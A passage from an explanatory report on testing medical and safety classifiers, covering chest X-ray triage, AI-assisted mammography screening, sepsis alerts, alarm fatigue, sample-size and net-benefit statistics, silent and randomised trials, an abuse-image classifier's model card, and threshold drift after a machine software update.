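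The tool would be less safe than the radiologists if it ran at their sensitivity of 87.2%. Both missed 158 X-rays at that level, but 27 of the tool's misses were critical, compared with 14 of the radiologists'. A miss counted as critical if the radiologist who graded it would have phoned the referring doctor at once, checked whether someone had already acted, or asked for follow-up imaging. The tool's critical misses fell to the radiologists' level only at a sensitivity of 95.4%, when it missed about 57 X-rays, roughly a quarter of them critical. In *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, Plesner suggests that radiologists make milder mistakes because they consider the patient's clinical situation.

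One of the patients, a 67-year-old woman, had a tumour that looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. The radiologist had sent her for a CT scan. The tool would have called her X-ray normal at the 98% setting but not at 99%. Another woman had a faint rib fracture that the original report missed and the tool missed at every setting. That fracture was apparently the only miss left at 99.9%, but one miss in 1,231 is weak evidence for such a high figure. By the formula for Neyman-Pearson thresholds, the true sensitivity at that setting could be as low as 99.6% at 95% confidence.

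Extra readings can also harm patients if there are too few radiologists. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report. Suppose a department can read 850 of every 1,000 X-rays it takes. At the 99% setting, 818 are left to read, so it keeps up. At 99.9%, 908 are left, so it falls behind by 58. The stricter setting prevents about 6 false "normal" reports but delays reports on about 40 abnormal X-rays. A delay is usually less harmful than a false all-clear, but probably not if it lasts for months.

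The trade-off is easier where disease is rarer. Almost 63% of the Danish X-rays were abnormal, while *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* gives a range of 1% to 20% for screening. If 5% were abnormal and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the 99% setting would clear about 447 normal X-rays per 1,000 people and miss 0.5 abnormal ones.

Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) have since run a larger, prospective test in the UK, reported in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*. They ran a commercial tool for a year at five hospital sites, without anyone acting on its results. The tool classified 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays as normal. Roughly 750 of these conflicted with the radiologists' reports, but 412 of the conflicts arose because language software had misread a report. Experts judged 31 of the rest to be clinically significant misses. For every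 1,000 patients, the tool classified 197 X-rays as normal and made 0.5 clinically significant misses.

The two studies counted different things, so the British result may not be as much better than the Danish one as it looks. The Danish figures include trivial findings. The British experts reviewed only the X-rays on which the tool and the radiologist disagreed, so they did not count abnormalities that both missed, and the Danish reports suggest that radiologists miss a good deal. Storey and colleagues put the rate of missed significant abnormalities at 0.05% of all X-rays and 0.25%, or one in 400, of those the tool classified as normal. The second figure is more relevant to a patient who gets an automatic report.

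UK rules still require a person to sign each report. If that changed, hospitals would no longer routinely compare the software's findings with a radiologist's. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists instead re-read a random sample of the automatic reports. At the British miss rate, they would have to re-read about 400 to find one significant miss.

### A safety net behind the radiologist

In Germany's breast-screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior colleague and decide whether to recall her for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of software from the company Vara at 12 screening sites. The study covered 461,818 women aged 50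 to 69 between July 2021 and February 2023. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used the software.

Vara's software tags the least suspicious examinations, close to 60% of the total, as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It activates a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5% and abstains on the remaining 40% or so. The safety net stays hidden while the radiologist reads the images. If the radiologist calls the examination unsuspicious, an alert marks the suspicious area and prompts a second look. The radiologist can accept or reject the alert. Because the alert comes after the radiologist's own judgement, it reduces the risk of automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine.

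Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077. After discussion, they recalled 541 women, and 204 of them had cancer. One alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. There were 1.7 needless recalls per cancer, compared with about 6 among all women whose radiologists used the software. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected. That may be too strong, because every woman had two readers and the second might have caught some of the cancers. It is also unclear how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts pointed to real cancers.

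Radiologists still read the images that the software tagged "normal". They recalled 1,905 women from this group, 20 of whom had cancer. That is 94 needless recalls for each cancer found, far more than with the safety net. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if the software had closed all the tagged cases itself, the reading workload would have been 57% lower, recalls 15% lower and the detection rate 17% higher than with ordinary double reading.

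However, that calculation counts only the cancers that radiologists found, and the tag may have made them less attentive. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those the software left undecided. They found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 tagged examinations when at least one of the two radiologists used the software, and 2.3 when neither did. These rates are based on 20 and 25 cancers, so the difference could be due to chance. Radiologists also recalled slightly more of the tagged women when they used the software, which does not fit the idea that the tag made them less attentive.

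### Radiologists chose when to use the software

After statistical adjustment, the results per 1,000 women were as follows:

| | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Invasive cancers | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Recalls without cancer | 30.7 | 32.6 |
| Biopsies without cancer | 3.7 | 3.9 |

The software seems to have found an extra cancer per 1,000 women without adding needless recalls or biopsies. But PRAIM did not assign women to the two groups at random. Radiologists chose a viewing program for each examination after the worklist had shown them whether the examination was tagged "normal". Some read all the tagged examinations in Vara's program and the rest in their old one, partly because Vara's program at first couldn't enlarge all four images together. The women whose examinations were read without the software were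 therefore more likely to have cancer from the start.

This forced the team to change its planned analysis. For each combination of radiologists and tag, the team estimated how likely the radiologists were to use the software, and gave the most weight to examinations where they were about equally likely to use it or not. Before this adjustment, radiologists recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 with the software and 38.4 without it. The adjusted rates were 37.4 and 38.3.

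The method can correct for the tag and for differences between radiologists, but not for unrecorded reasons. For example, a radiologist might glance at a difficult image and then switch programs. The team also ran the analysis on a made-up intervention that should have had no effect and found a difference of 0.8%. This is reassuring, but the margin of error ran from −10% to +12%, so a moderate bias could remain. Vara staff co-wrote the study.

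The Swedish MASAI trial avoided this problem by assigning women at random. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women. For half of the women, software sent each examination to one or two radiologists according to its risk score and marked suspicious areas. For the other half, two radiologists read every examination without the software. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that the trial had earlier found a 44% cut in the reading workload and a 29% rise in cancers detected.

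The new results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the software as no worse if they could rule out a 20% rise in interval cancers. They narrowly ruled it out, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. ecancer therefore overstates the result when it reports that the software reduces later diagnoses by 12%. The trial is good evidence that one radiologist can safely replace two for many women, but weaker evidence that screening with the software misses fewer cancers.

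### Cancers that did not need finding

Screening can also detect disease that would never have troubled the patient, which is called overdiagnosis. For example, ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) consists of abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some cases become invasive and others never do any harm, but doctors can't reliably tell which will, so they treat most of them. Patients whose DCIS would have stayed harmless are therefore exposed to surgery and anxiety without benefit.

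In PRAIM, DCIS made up 6 of the 10 extra cancers detected per 10,000 women. If all of those cases were harmless, the software would have led to needless treatment for 6 women in 10,000 and earlier treatment of an invasive cancer for 4. The benefit to those 4 is uncertain, because the margin of error for invasive cancers includes no gain. If most of the DCIS would have become invasive, nearly all of the extra detections helped. Eisemann and colleagues expect two to three years of follow-up to reduce this uncertainty.

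MASAI already has such a follow-up. Its sensitivities and interval-cancer rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it, a difference of 1.4, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. If those differences are accurate, most of the additional cancers would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Some would have been found at that screening or later, when treatment might have been harder, and others might never have caused harm. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in situ cancers, which makes harmless DCIS a less likely explanation, but slow-growing invasive cancers can also be overdiagnosed.

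Sensitivity includes overdiagnosed cancers as correct detections, so a lower threshold can appear to improve a screening programme even if all the additional cancers detected are harmless. In the cost matrix described earlier, overdiagnosis reduces the average benefit of a correct alarm and so raises the best threshold.

### Sepsis alerts before and after an update

Hospital software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, has to interrupt people who are busy with something else, whereas a mammography alert reaches a specialist who is already looking at the images. Missed cases and late alerts are both dangerous. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites studies that link each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

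Epic Systems, a large American electronic health records company, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model flagged 6,971 patients, or 18%, but caught only 843 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors were already treating many of the sepsis patients the model caught. Only 183 of those it caught had not received timely antibiotics, or one in 38 of all flagged patients.

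Epic had reported better figures. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the team considered its definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes, too imprecise. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs for this first version from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

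Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adapt to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it in live use at four American health systems, over 227,091 hospital visits. To compare the sites, they chose a threshold for each that gave 60% sensitivity.

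| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (on a scale of 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of a reliable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Sensitivity if the excluded cases count as misses | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The second version did better than the first at every site and threshold. At Michigan, it reached 60% sensitivity, compared with 33% for the first version in 2021 at about the same specificity. But the model is unreliable in the first hour of a visit unless a blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. The last row of the table counts these patients as misses, which is closer to what a hospital would experience and lowers Michigan's sensitivity to 42%.

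The thresholds range from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different sensitivity. Google's mammography system also needed a new threshold when British screening sites tried it, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

Precision also depends on what counts as an alert. Epic's model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. If every alert is counted, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for a patient for eight hours, which greatly reduces the total, but most of the remaining alerts are still false. The study did not measure whether the model saves lives.

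### Alarm fatigue

Staff who hear many false alarms may start to ignore alarms or respond to them more slowly. This effect, called alarm fatigue, can cancel out the benefit of a lower threshold.

In the earlier example with 10,000 cases, lowering the threshold raised sensitivity from 90% to 98% and the number of alarms from 585 to 2,078. If staff respond to 90% of alarms at the higher threshold, they help 81 of the 100 people in danger. If the extra alarms at the lower threshold reduce the response rate to 80%, they help only 78. Fewer people get help at the lower threshold whenever the response rate falls by more than about 8% of its previous level.

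Hospital and clinic staff often respond to far fewer than 90% of alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a review in which doctors overrode 49% to 96% of computer alerts about drugs. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* describes two large hospitals where the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. In intensive care, *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* puts device alarms at about 820 per patient per day and cites studies in which over 80% of alarms required no action.

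Overriding an alert can be the right decision, though. If 90% of alerts are false, a doctor who overrides 90% of them may be making no mistakes. The example above assumes that staff ignore true alarms as readily as false ones, and override rates alone can't show whether they do.

Ancker and colleagues tried to measure the effect of alert volume directly, using records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York. The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders, such as a prompt to offer a vaccine, and almost none of the alerts about drug interactions and allergies. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. Repeated reminders about the same patient also lowered acceptance.

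If that effect applied to the 10,000 cases, the lower threshold would reduce the response rate by only about 5%, because it adds just 0.15 alarms per case. The number of people helped would still rise, but by 3% instead of 9%. In a ward where each patient sets off hundreds of alarms, the result could be quite different.

The 30% figure comes from a comparison between clinicians, so it may partly reflect other differences between them. Clinicians with sicker patients get more reminders and have less time for each, and the study could adjust for this only roughly. Some of its other findings don't fit a simple account of fatigue. Acceptance of six new reminders did not decline in the months after their launch, and clinicians who received more drug alerts accepted more reminders. Earlier research is also divided. Ancker and colleagues cite one study in which responses to an alert about clinical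 trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, and two others that found no link between the number of alerts and the share overridden.

Much of the remaining evidence is self-reported by nurses. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found no agreed definition of alarm fatigue. Questionnaires were the most common way to measure it, and only six studies used observation or direct measurements such as response times. *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care*, a survey of neonatal and pediatric intensive care nurses, found only a weak association between alarm fatigue and the reasons nurses gave for missed care. It is well established that staff disregard most alerts, and fairly likely that more alerts make this worse. None of these studies tested the effect on patients directly by changing a threshold and then counting how many got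 help.

Precision alone doesn't seem to determine whether people respond to alerts. Radiologists accepted almost half of the safety-net alerts in PRAIM, although only 9% of the alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. Epic's second model had higher precision at all four sites. The PRAIM alerts appeared in fewer than one examination in 100, and the radiologist could check the marked area immediately.

Alarms can also go to someone whose only task is to sort them. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes software that compared 25,104 X-rays with the reports radiologists had written and flagged 5,289 disagreements. More than 99% of the flags were of no clinical use. An outside radiologist dismissed most of them, in about three seconds each on average, and identified 47 clinically relevant findings missing from the reports. The review took less than five hours.

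## How is the effect of a safety measure tested?

The software that compared 25,104 chest X-rays with their reports helped identify 47 findings that radiologists had overlooked. That count excludes findings that both the radiologists and the software missed, because nobody rechecked those X-rays. A test of a safety measure has to estimate these undetected errors and compare them with the errors that would have occurred without the measure.

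### Comparing like with like

Most safety measures reduce one kind of error and increase the other. Suppose a hospital adds a second check to the classifier from the 10,000-case table. Sensitivity rises from 90% to 94%, and specificity falls from 95% to 92%. The hospital could have achieved some of that gain without the second check by lowering the threshold, so a fair test compares the new system with the old one at a threshold that also gives 92% specificity. If the old system catches 93% of dangerous cases at that threshold, the second check adds one percentage point of sensitivity instead of four.

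Testers therefore fix one error rate and report the other, with its margin of error. When both rates move, the result is hard to judge. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* describes a filter for 2,257 mammography examinations that had led radiologists to recall the woman for more tests. The software scored each suspicious spot, and the filter would have cancelled the recalls with the lowest scores. This would have prevented 30.1% of the needless recalls but lowered sensitivity from 96.7% to 91.1%. About 600 women would have been spared a needless recall and 17 cancers would have been missed, or 36 women spared per cancer missed. The margin of error on the loss of sensitivity runs from 3.1 to 8.0 points, so the true ratio could be from about 25 to 64. The radiologists might also have done as well by recalling fewer borderline cases themselves. Only a comparison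 at equal sensitivity could settle this.

Averaging results across studies doesn't help if each study used a different operating point. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares recall rates with and without AI in six studies. With AI, the rate was 21% lower in one American practice and 13% higher in a Spanish programme. The review attributes the direction of the change to the threshold and to how each programme settled disagreements. It gives no average for the savings in reading time, because they depend on the threshold the operator chooses.

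The threshold also has to be chosen using different data from the data used to test it. The threshold that designers set earlier at the lowest score among 59 dangerous cases misses none of those 59, but it misses about one in 60 new ones. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the software's developer chose a threshold using 10,000 cases from each of two screening centres. The researchers then removed every examination of those women, from any year, before drawing 25,000 other women per centre for the test. If they had removed only the examinations the developer had used, the test data would still have included earlier and later pictures of the same breasts.

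Some tests check only whether a new system is worse than the old one by more than a set margin, so the result depends on the size of that margin. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography software on 115,973 women from five British screening services and allowed a margin of five percentage points. The first human reader had a specificity of 95.2%. The software could have passed with a specificity just above 90.2%, which would have raised false alarms from 48 to about 98 per 1,000 women without cancer. Its actual specificity was 94.3%, or 57 false alarms per 1,000, so the wide margin did not affect the result.

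Results by subgroup are essential but often very imprecise. In the same test, the software's sensitivity for women of mixed ethnicity was 4.8 percentage points below the first reader's, with a margin of error from 16 points below to no difference. The group had 1,132 women, of whom about 20 would have had cancer at the overall rate of 1.7%, so a difference of one cancer would account for the whole gap. The study reports no systematic disparities between groups, but with groups of this size it was unlikely to detect any except the largest.

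### How much data a rare failure demands

If a test on *n* dangerous cases finds no misses, the upper limit for the true miss rate is roughly 3/*n* at 95% confidence, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A system that missed none of 100 dangerous cases could still have a miss rate of 3%.

To show a miss rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, testers need about 3,000 dangerous cases and no misses. At a base rate of 1%, they have to collect 300,000 cases to get them. Every miss in the test raises the requirement:

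| Misses in the test | Dangerous cases needed | Total cases at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 470,000 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 630,000 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 1,050,000 |
| 12 | 19,400 | 1,940,000 |

A good system can easily fail the smallest of these tests. If its true miss rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 dangerous cases without a miss. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the testers would have to plan for the test in the last row of the table.

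Comparing two systems can take even more data. Suppose a new filter halves the miss rate from 2% to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two separate groups of people, testers need about 2,300 dangerous cases in each group, which means about 460,000 people in total at a 1% base rate. They need far fewer if they can run both filters on the same cases. If the new filter catches half of the old one's misses and adds none of its own, six newly caught cases are enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, and 600 dangerous cases would contain six on average.

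Testers can also gather dangerous cases from many hospitals or archives instead of waiting for new ones, which makes 3,000 a realistic number for common cancers. But an archive holds only the cases that somebody found, so it probably has too few of the kind that everyone overlooks.

### Net benefit

Even with precise figures for both errors, someone has to weigh them against each other. Net benefit does this in a single number:

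net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of correct alarms, FP the number of false alarms and N the number of cases. The threshold probability t is the lowest risk at which an alarm is worthwhile. It also determines how much each false alarm counts against a correct one. At t = 0.01, the factor t/(1 − t) is 1/99, so 99 false alarms cancel out one correct alarm.

At t = 0.01, the first setting in the 10,000-case table, with 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, has a net benefit of 0.0090 − 0.0005 = 0.0085. This is equivalent to 85 correct alarms and no false ones in 10,000 cases. The second, more cautious setting has 98 correct alarms and 1,980 false ones, so its net benefit is 0.0098 − 0.0020 = 0.0078. It catches more dangerous cases but is worse than the first setting at this value of t.

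| | t = 0.002 | t = 0.01 | t = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarms at all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First setting | 0.0089 | 0.0085 | 0.0035 |
| Second setting | 0.0094 | 0.0078 | −0.0122 |
| An alarm for every case | 0.0080 | 0 | −0.1000 |

A decision curve plots net benefit against t for each option, including the two trivial ones. The curves for the two settings cross at t = 0.54%, which corresponds to the ratio of 186 found earlier. At t = 10%, the second setting does more harm than switching the classifier off.

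Net benefit has a margin of error. The second setting caught 8 more of the 100 dangerous cases, but with a sample this small the true gain could be from about 4 to 15. It would need to catch 15 more to break even at t = 0.01, so we can be fairly confident, but not certain, that it falls short. Net benefit also treats every correct alarm as equally useful, so overdiagnosis raises it, just as it raises sensitivity.

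Van Calster and colleagues, whose guidance supplied the ADNEX example, assess 32 performance measures for medical models. They recommend reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the scores for patients with and without the disease. They warn against accuracy and F1 because a model with wrong probabilities can score better on them than a model with the right ones. For a system that abstains, testers would also report a risk-coverage curve and the error rate of whoever handles the cases it refers.

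### Why live results mislead

A deployed system produces far more data than any test, but for much of it the correct answer is unknown. If reviewers check only the alarms, they learn that 90 of the 585 alarms in the 10,000-case table were correct, but they don't learn about the 10 misses among the 9,415 cases that passed. If complaints reveal four of those misses, the system's sensitivity appears to be 90 out of 94, or 96%, when it is actually 90%. This overestimate grows when people search less for misses.

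The British test of Google's software shows how large this effect can be. Counting only the cancers that the screening services found at the time, the software had a sensitivity of 91.3%. When the study also counted cancers that appeared between screenings or at the next one, over 39 months of follow-up, the software's sensitivity was 54.1% and the first reader's was 43.7%. The 91.3% figure is too high because it leaves out every cancer that the human readers missed. Some of the later cancers were surely invisible or absent when the first picture was taken, though, so 54.1% is too low.

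Blocking a transaction can hide whether the block was correct. A bank that refuses a payment doesn't find out whether it was fraudulent, and has little reason to investigate. If the bank later retrains its classifier on the payments it accepted, the training data will have no examples of the kind it refused.

Acting on an alarm can also change the outcome, and the more cases this prevents, the less accurate the alarm appears. Suppose the 90 correct alarms are for sepsis, and doctors treat 50 of those patients so early that they never develop the full condition. The hospital then records 40 correct alarms, 545 false ones and 10 misses. Precision appears to be 6.8% instead of 15.4%, and sensitivity 80% instead of 90%.

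### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases but nobody sees or acts on its output. The alarms can't change the outcomes, and the cases are the ones the system will face in use. The year-long British test of software for normal chest X-rays worked this way. Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues (2024) report on eight months in South Birmingham in which a mammography tool called Mia ran unseen alongside two human readers (*Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*). The researchers reviewed the cases that both Mia and the readers flagged and the cases on which Mia and the readers disagreed, so they would not have found a cancer that neither flagged.

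The readers recalled 416 women in those eight months, and 78 of them had cancer. Even if Mia had flagged all 78, its true miss rate could still be almost 4% by the rule of three. A silent trial at one centre is therefore too small to show that the miss rate is low, but it can reveal practical faults quickly.

Live use can expose faults that tests on archived data would miss. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* covers 17,421 women who attended screening in Aberdeen in 2023. An old coding error ended staff members' computer sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity, so the images of 29.1% of the women never reached the AI. The AI also excluded 10.4% of the examinations it received because they fell outside its permitted uses. This left 10,889 women, or 63% of those eligible. At that coverage, a tool that catches 90% of the cancers in the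 images it reads would catch only about 57% of all cancers. The women whose images went missing had about the same cancer rate as the others, so the fault probably didn't distort the accuracy figures.

A silent trial can't show whether people respond to the alarms, or whether responding does any good.

### Random audits

Reviewers can look for misses in live use by checking a random sample of the cases that passed. In the 10,000-case example, a sample of 1,000 passed cases would contain one miss on average, and would contain none about a third of the time. If the reviewers find none, the miss rate among passed cases could still be 0.3%, which would mean 28 misses and a sensitivity of only 76%.

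Reviewers can find more misses with the same number of checks by sampling more heavily from groups where misses are more likely. Suppose 8 of the 10 misses are among the 1,000 passed cases with the highest scores, and reviewers check 500 of those and 500 of the other 8,415. They should find about four misses in the first group, and each counts twice in the estimate because they checked half the group. A miss in the second group would count almost 17 times, so finding even one would change the estimate greatly. Reviewers still need to sample that group because a dangerous case of an unfamiliar kind may have a very low score.

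Auditing blocked cases can be harder. A bank that refuses 10,000 payments a month could let a random 100 of them through. If 30 turned out to be fraudulent, the bank could estimate that about 30% of its refusals were correct, give or take ten percentage points, but it would have allowed 30 frauds to find out. An AI developer could not do this with requests for help with a weapon. It can have people read a sample of the blocked requests without answering them, but they often can't tell from the text what the user intended.

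### Randomised trials

Only a randomised trial measures the full effect of a safety measure, including how people respond to it. Researchers assign the measure to patients, users or hospitals at random, so the groups otherwise differ only by chance. In the German PRAIM study, radiologists chose when to use the software, and Eisemann and colleagues had to correct for that choice. The Swedish MASAI trial avoided this problem by assigning women at random.

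A hospital could test an alarm by computing every alert but displaying only a random half. The patients whose alerts are hidden show what happens without the warning. This solves the problem that a correct alarm can look false when treatment prevents the event it predicted. Hiding alerts is defensible only while doctors don't know whether the alerts help. Once they have good reason to think the alerts do help, a trial can still compare two thresholds or two versions of a filter.

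The main obstacle is the number of participants a trial needs. The MASAI trial enrolled almost 106,000 women and could only just rule out a 20% rise in interval cancers. For a harm much rarer than breast cancer, a trial usually has to measure something more frequent instead, such as the share of true alarms that get a response.

### OpenAI's classifier for abuse images

A classifier for images of child sexual abuse is unusually hard to test. Possessing the images is a crime in most countries, so outside researchers can't collect their own test set. No developer of such a classifier had published a model card, a document that describes how a model works and how well it performed, until OpenAI (2026) did so in November. OpenAI released the card with a classifier that vetted organisations can use for free. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for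 reports of such material, helped to train and evaluate the classifier on images from past cases.

According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), the card explains why precision on a held-out test set can be very different from precision on real traffic. ROOST makes free safety software and has connected the classifier to its own review tool. Most of the difference comes from the base rate. Suppose a classifier catches 85% of abusive images and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones:

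| | Test set | Live uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive images | 1,000 | 100 |
| Harmless images | 1,000 | 10 million |
| Correct flags | 850 | 85 |
| False flags | 1 | 10,000 |
| Precision | 99.9% | 0.8% |

The classifier is equally good in both columns. To reach a precision of 72% on those uploads, it would have to cut its false flags from 10,000 to 33, or about one in every 300,000 harmless images.

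Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) relays a figure from one early user, fal, a company that hosts image-generating models. Reviewers there confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images. At another company, invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. These figures don't show that the classifier works better at fal, because one counts only high-confidence flags while the other apparently counts all of them, and a reviewer can confirm an image without a ban following. Abuse images may also be more common on one service. Many services also remove known images first, using the kind of matching that Apple planned, which lowers the base rate of abuse images among those that remain and therefore lowers the classifier's precision.

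OpenAI's own comparison on user-uploaded images comes closer to holding one error rate constant. OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Flagged images would then be about twice as likely to show abuse, which matches the arithmetic (1/0.52 = 1.9). This is good evidence that reviewers will see fewer harmless images, but it is little help in estimating the miss rate, because abusive images that both tools missed would probably not appear in either count.

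The test on past cases can measure misses, and the miss rate differs sharply between groups. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report that the main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups on the card. The classifier therefore missed about 39% of the images in the first group, at least two and a half times the rate in any other. This gap would be hard to see in an overall sensitivity figure if Black children appear in only a small share of the test images. ROOST adds that the classifier also does worse on images of the youngest children, and that OpenAI has not tested it on video.

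Rodriguez and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether rival classifiers do better, because their developers don't publish such figures. They also note that American racial categories poorly describe how a child looks in an image. The test images came from past cases, so they may include too few of the kind that existing tools and hotlines miss. The card calls for shared, independent benchmarks, so that competing classifiers would at least face the same test.

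A test can also be too far removed from the harm it is meant to predict. OpenAI describes a shift in how it tests the filters around its image generator, from checking whether images match a list of forbidden categories towards measuring the harmful results it has seen in actual use.

### A software update in Aberdeen

Even a well-tested threshold can fail later. Mia, the tool from the South Birmingham trial, was also tested on 55,916 mammograms that the Aberdeen screening service took between 2016 and 2019. Its developer had not evaluated it on the model of X-ray machine that Aberdeen used. At the threshold it came with, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the service had recalled 5.0%.

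The developer used part of the data to set a new threshold for the service. The researchers then noticed that Mia's recall rate jumped on four of the machines, at a different time on each. Mia itself had not changed, but image records showed that each jump followed an update of the machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Share of women Mia would recall, by month | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
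| Share the first human reader recalled, by month | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |
| Threshold finally chosen for Mia | 0.2712 | 0.4319 |

The new images seem to have hardly affected the human readers, so the images were probably no worse for diagnosis, but they led Mia to give higher scores. With a separate threshold for each software version, Mia would have recalled 13.0% of the women and caught 91.4% of the cancers that screening had found. The first reader recalled 5.4% and caught 86.1%.

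Because the machines got the update on different dates, the researchers could rule out most other causes, such as a change in the women who attended. A service that updates all its machines on one day wouldn't have that advantage. It was also lucky that the update raised the scores, because a threefold rise in recalls would overwhelm a clinic within days and force someone to investigate. If the update had lowered the scores, recalls would have dropped, and staff might have welcomed the lighter workload while cancers went undetected.

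The classifier can change too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* notes that developers regularly update commercial mammography tools. Each update can shift the scores even if the new version ranks patients better, so a threshold tested on one version may not suit the next.

### Watching for drift

Changes like these, in which the cases or their link to the outcome come to differ from those in the test, are called drift. The simplest way to monitor for drift is to count alarms, which does not require knowing the correct answers. Suppose a screening service sees 250 women a week and its software normally flags 12% of them, or 30. Chance alone moves that number by about five either way, so a jump to 75 is obvious in the first week.

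A fall in sensitivity is much harder to detect. With 8 cancers per 1,000 women, the service screens two women with cancer a week. Telling a sensitivity of 80% from one of 90% takes about 70 cancers, or eight months of screening, and that assumes someone finds the cancers the software missed.

Google's mammography software was tested in a silent trial at 12 London sites in 2023, with thresholds based on data from 2016. After about two weeks, the software was flagging 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team raised the thresholds, and the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. The AUC was 0.98 in both the older data and the trial, so the software still ranked women as well as before and only the thresholds needed changing. The software's and the readers' rates both varied so much from week to week that a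 smaller shift would have been hard to notice.

Resetting a threshold to restore the old alarm rate is quick, but it is safe only if the base rate has stayed the same. If the disease has become more common, the system should produce more alarms, and forcing the rate back down makes it miss the extra cases. The correct adjustment is then in the opposite direction. If the base rate rises from 1% to 3% and nothing else changes, the odds for every patient are about three times as high as the model estimates. A patient with a score of 0.5% has a true risk of 1.5%, so at a threshold of 1% she should now set off an alarm. Labelled cases can distinguish this situation from the one in Aberdeen, but alarm counts can't.

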